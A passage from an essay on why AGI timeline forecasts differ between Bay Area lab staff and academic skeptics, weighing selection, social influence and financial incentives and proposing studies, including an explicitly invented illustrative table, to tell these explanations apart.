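The person with five friends can correct their mistake in the same way. When they discover that all five were repeating one report, they should go from 89% back to 33%, because the report is still worth something. If they then learn that the report was worthless, they should go back to 20%. Nothing they have learned about their friends justifies going below 20%. A skeptic makes the mistake of going too low if they hear that the scene has parties, slogans and shares worth millions, and conclude from this that AGI must be far away.

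Academic skepticism has to face the same test, and each of the social explanations applies to it:

- **Selection:** If believers leave universities for the labs, the academics who remain will be more skeptical than academics used to be, even if none of them has changed their mind. In the example of the 10,000 researchers, belief outside San Francisco fell from 10% to 7.4% in this way.
- **Social influence:** Academics who take self-improving AI seriously risk ridicule, as Field and colleagues heard. Skeptics can also count one objection five times. If it halves the odds each time, someone who starts at 20% will end below 1%.
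- **Incentives:** A professor whose expertise would lose its value if AGI arrived has a reason to hope that it won't, and some critics of AI earn money from books and newsletters about its failures.

Academics also have evidence, including decades of failed promises. The pressures may not be equally strong. Few professors would lose close to $44 million if they were wrong about AGI, but a student who looks foolish to a supervisor may lose a career. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct a forecast for it.

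Professors may doubt AGI to protect their status, and lab staff may expect it because they own shares in their companies. Even if both accusations are true, the two sides would still have to argue about whether AI research can speed itself up, how much of the economy needs slow real-world experiments, and whether current methods can learn as people do.

### Data that would separate the explanations

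A study of people who move to San Francisco would tell more than any number of interviews at parties. Suppose researchers recorded forecasts from people who were about to move and from similar people who were staying where they were, and asked both groups again two years later. (The dates are invented.)

| Group | Median date for AGI before | Median date two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
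| People who moved | 2035 | 2031 | 4 years earlier |
| People who stayed | 2038 | 2036 | 2 years earlier |

Before they left home, the movers already predicted AGI three years sooner than the other group did, which would be selection. Both groups' predicted dates then shifted two years earlier, probably because of news that everyone could see. The movers' dates shifted by another two years, which would have come from something about living in San Francisco. That could be social influence, but it could also be inside information, so the researchers would need to compare movers who joined a lab with movers who didn't.

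Other records would help with what remains:

- **People who leave.** Researchers could check whether people who move away drift back toward later dates, the same test that would suit guests of The Curve. They would need forecasts from before the departure.
- **Staff of the same lab in other cities.** A Google DeepMind researcher in London can use much the same unreleased models as one on the peninsula and owns shares in the same company, but goes to different parties. If their forecasts match, the parties probably don't matter much. Employees whom the company transferred would make the best comparison, since they didn't choose their city because of what they believed.
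- **Shareholdings.** Two people hired a few months apart to do the same job can own shares of very different value because the price jumped in between. That difference is mostly luck. If the richer one consistently expects AGI sooner, money is a likely reason. Comparing employees who sell their shares with those who keep them would be less useful, because people who doubt the company have more reason to sell.
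- **How people respond to one another.** One of Clarke's commenters suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. Researchers could extend this by showing some people five opinions that all come from one source, and checking whether they count it five times.

Even the best of these studies would measure only why forecasts change. The Samotsvety forecaster and the reader who disagreed could both accept that moving to the Bay Area shortens people's timelines by two years, and still disagree about whether that makes their forecasts better or worse. To find out, researchers would also have to ask both movers and people who stayed at home for predictions about the next year or two, then compare their accuracy.
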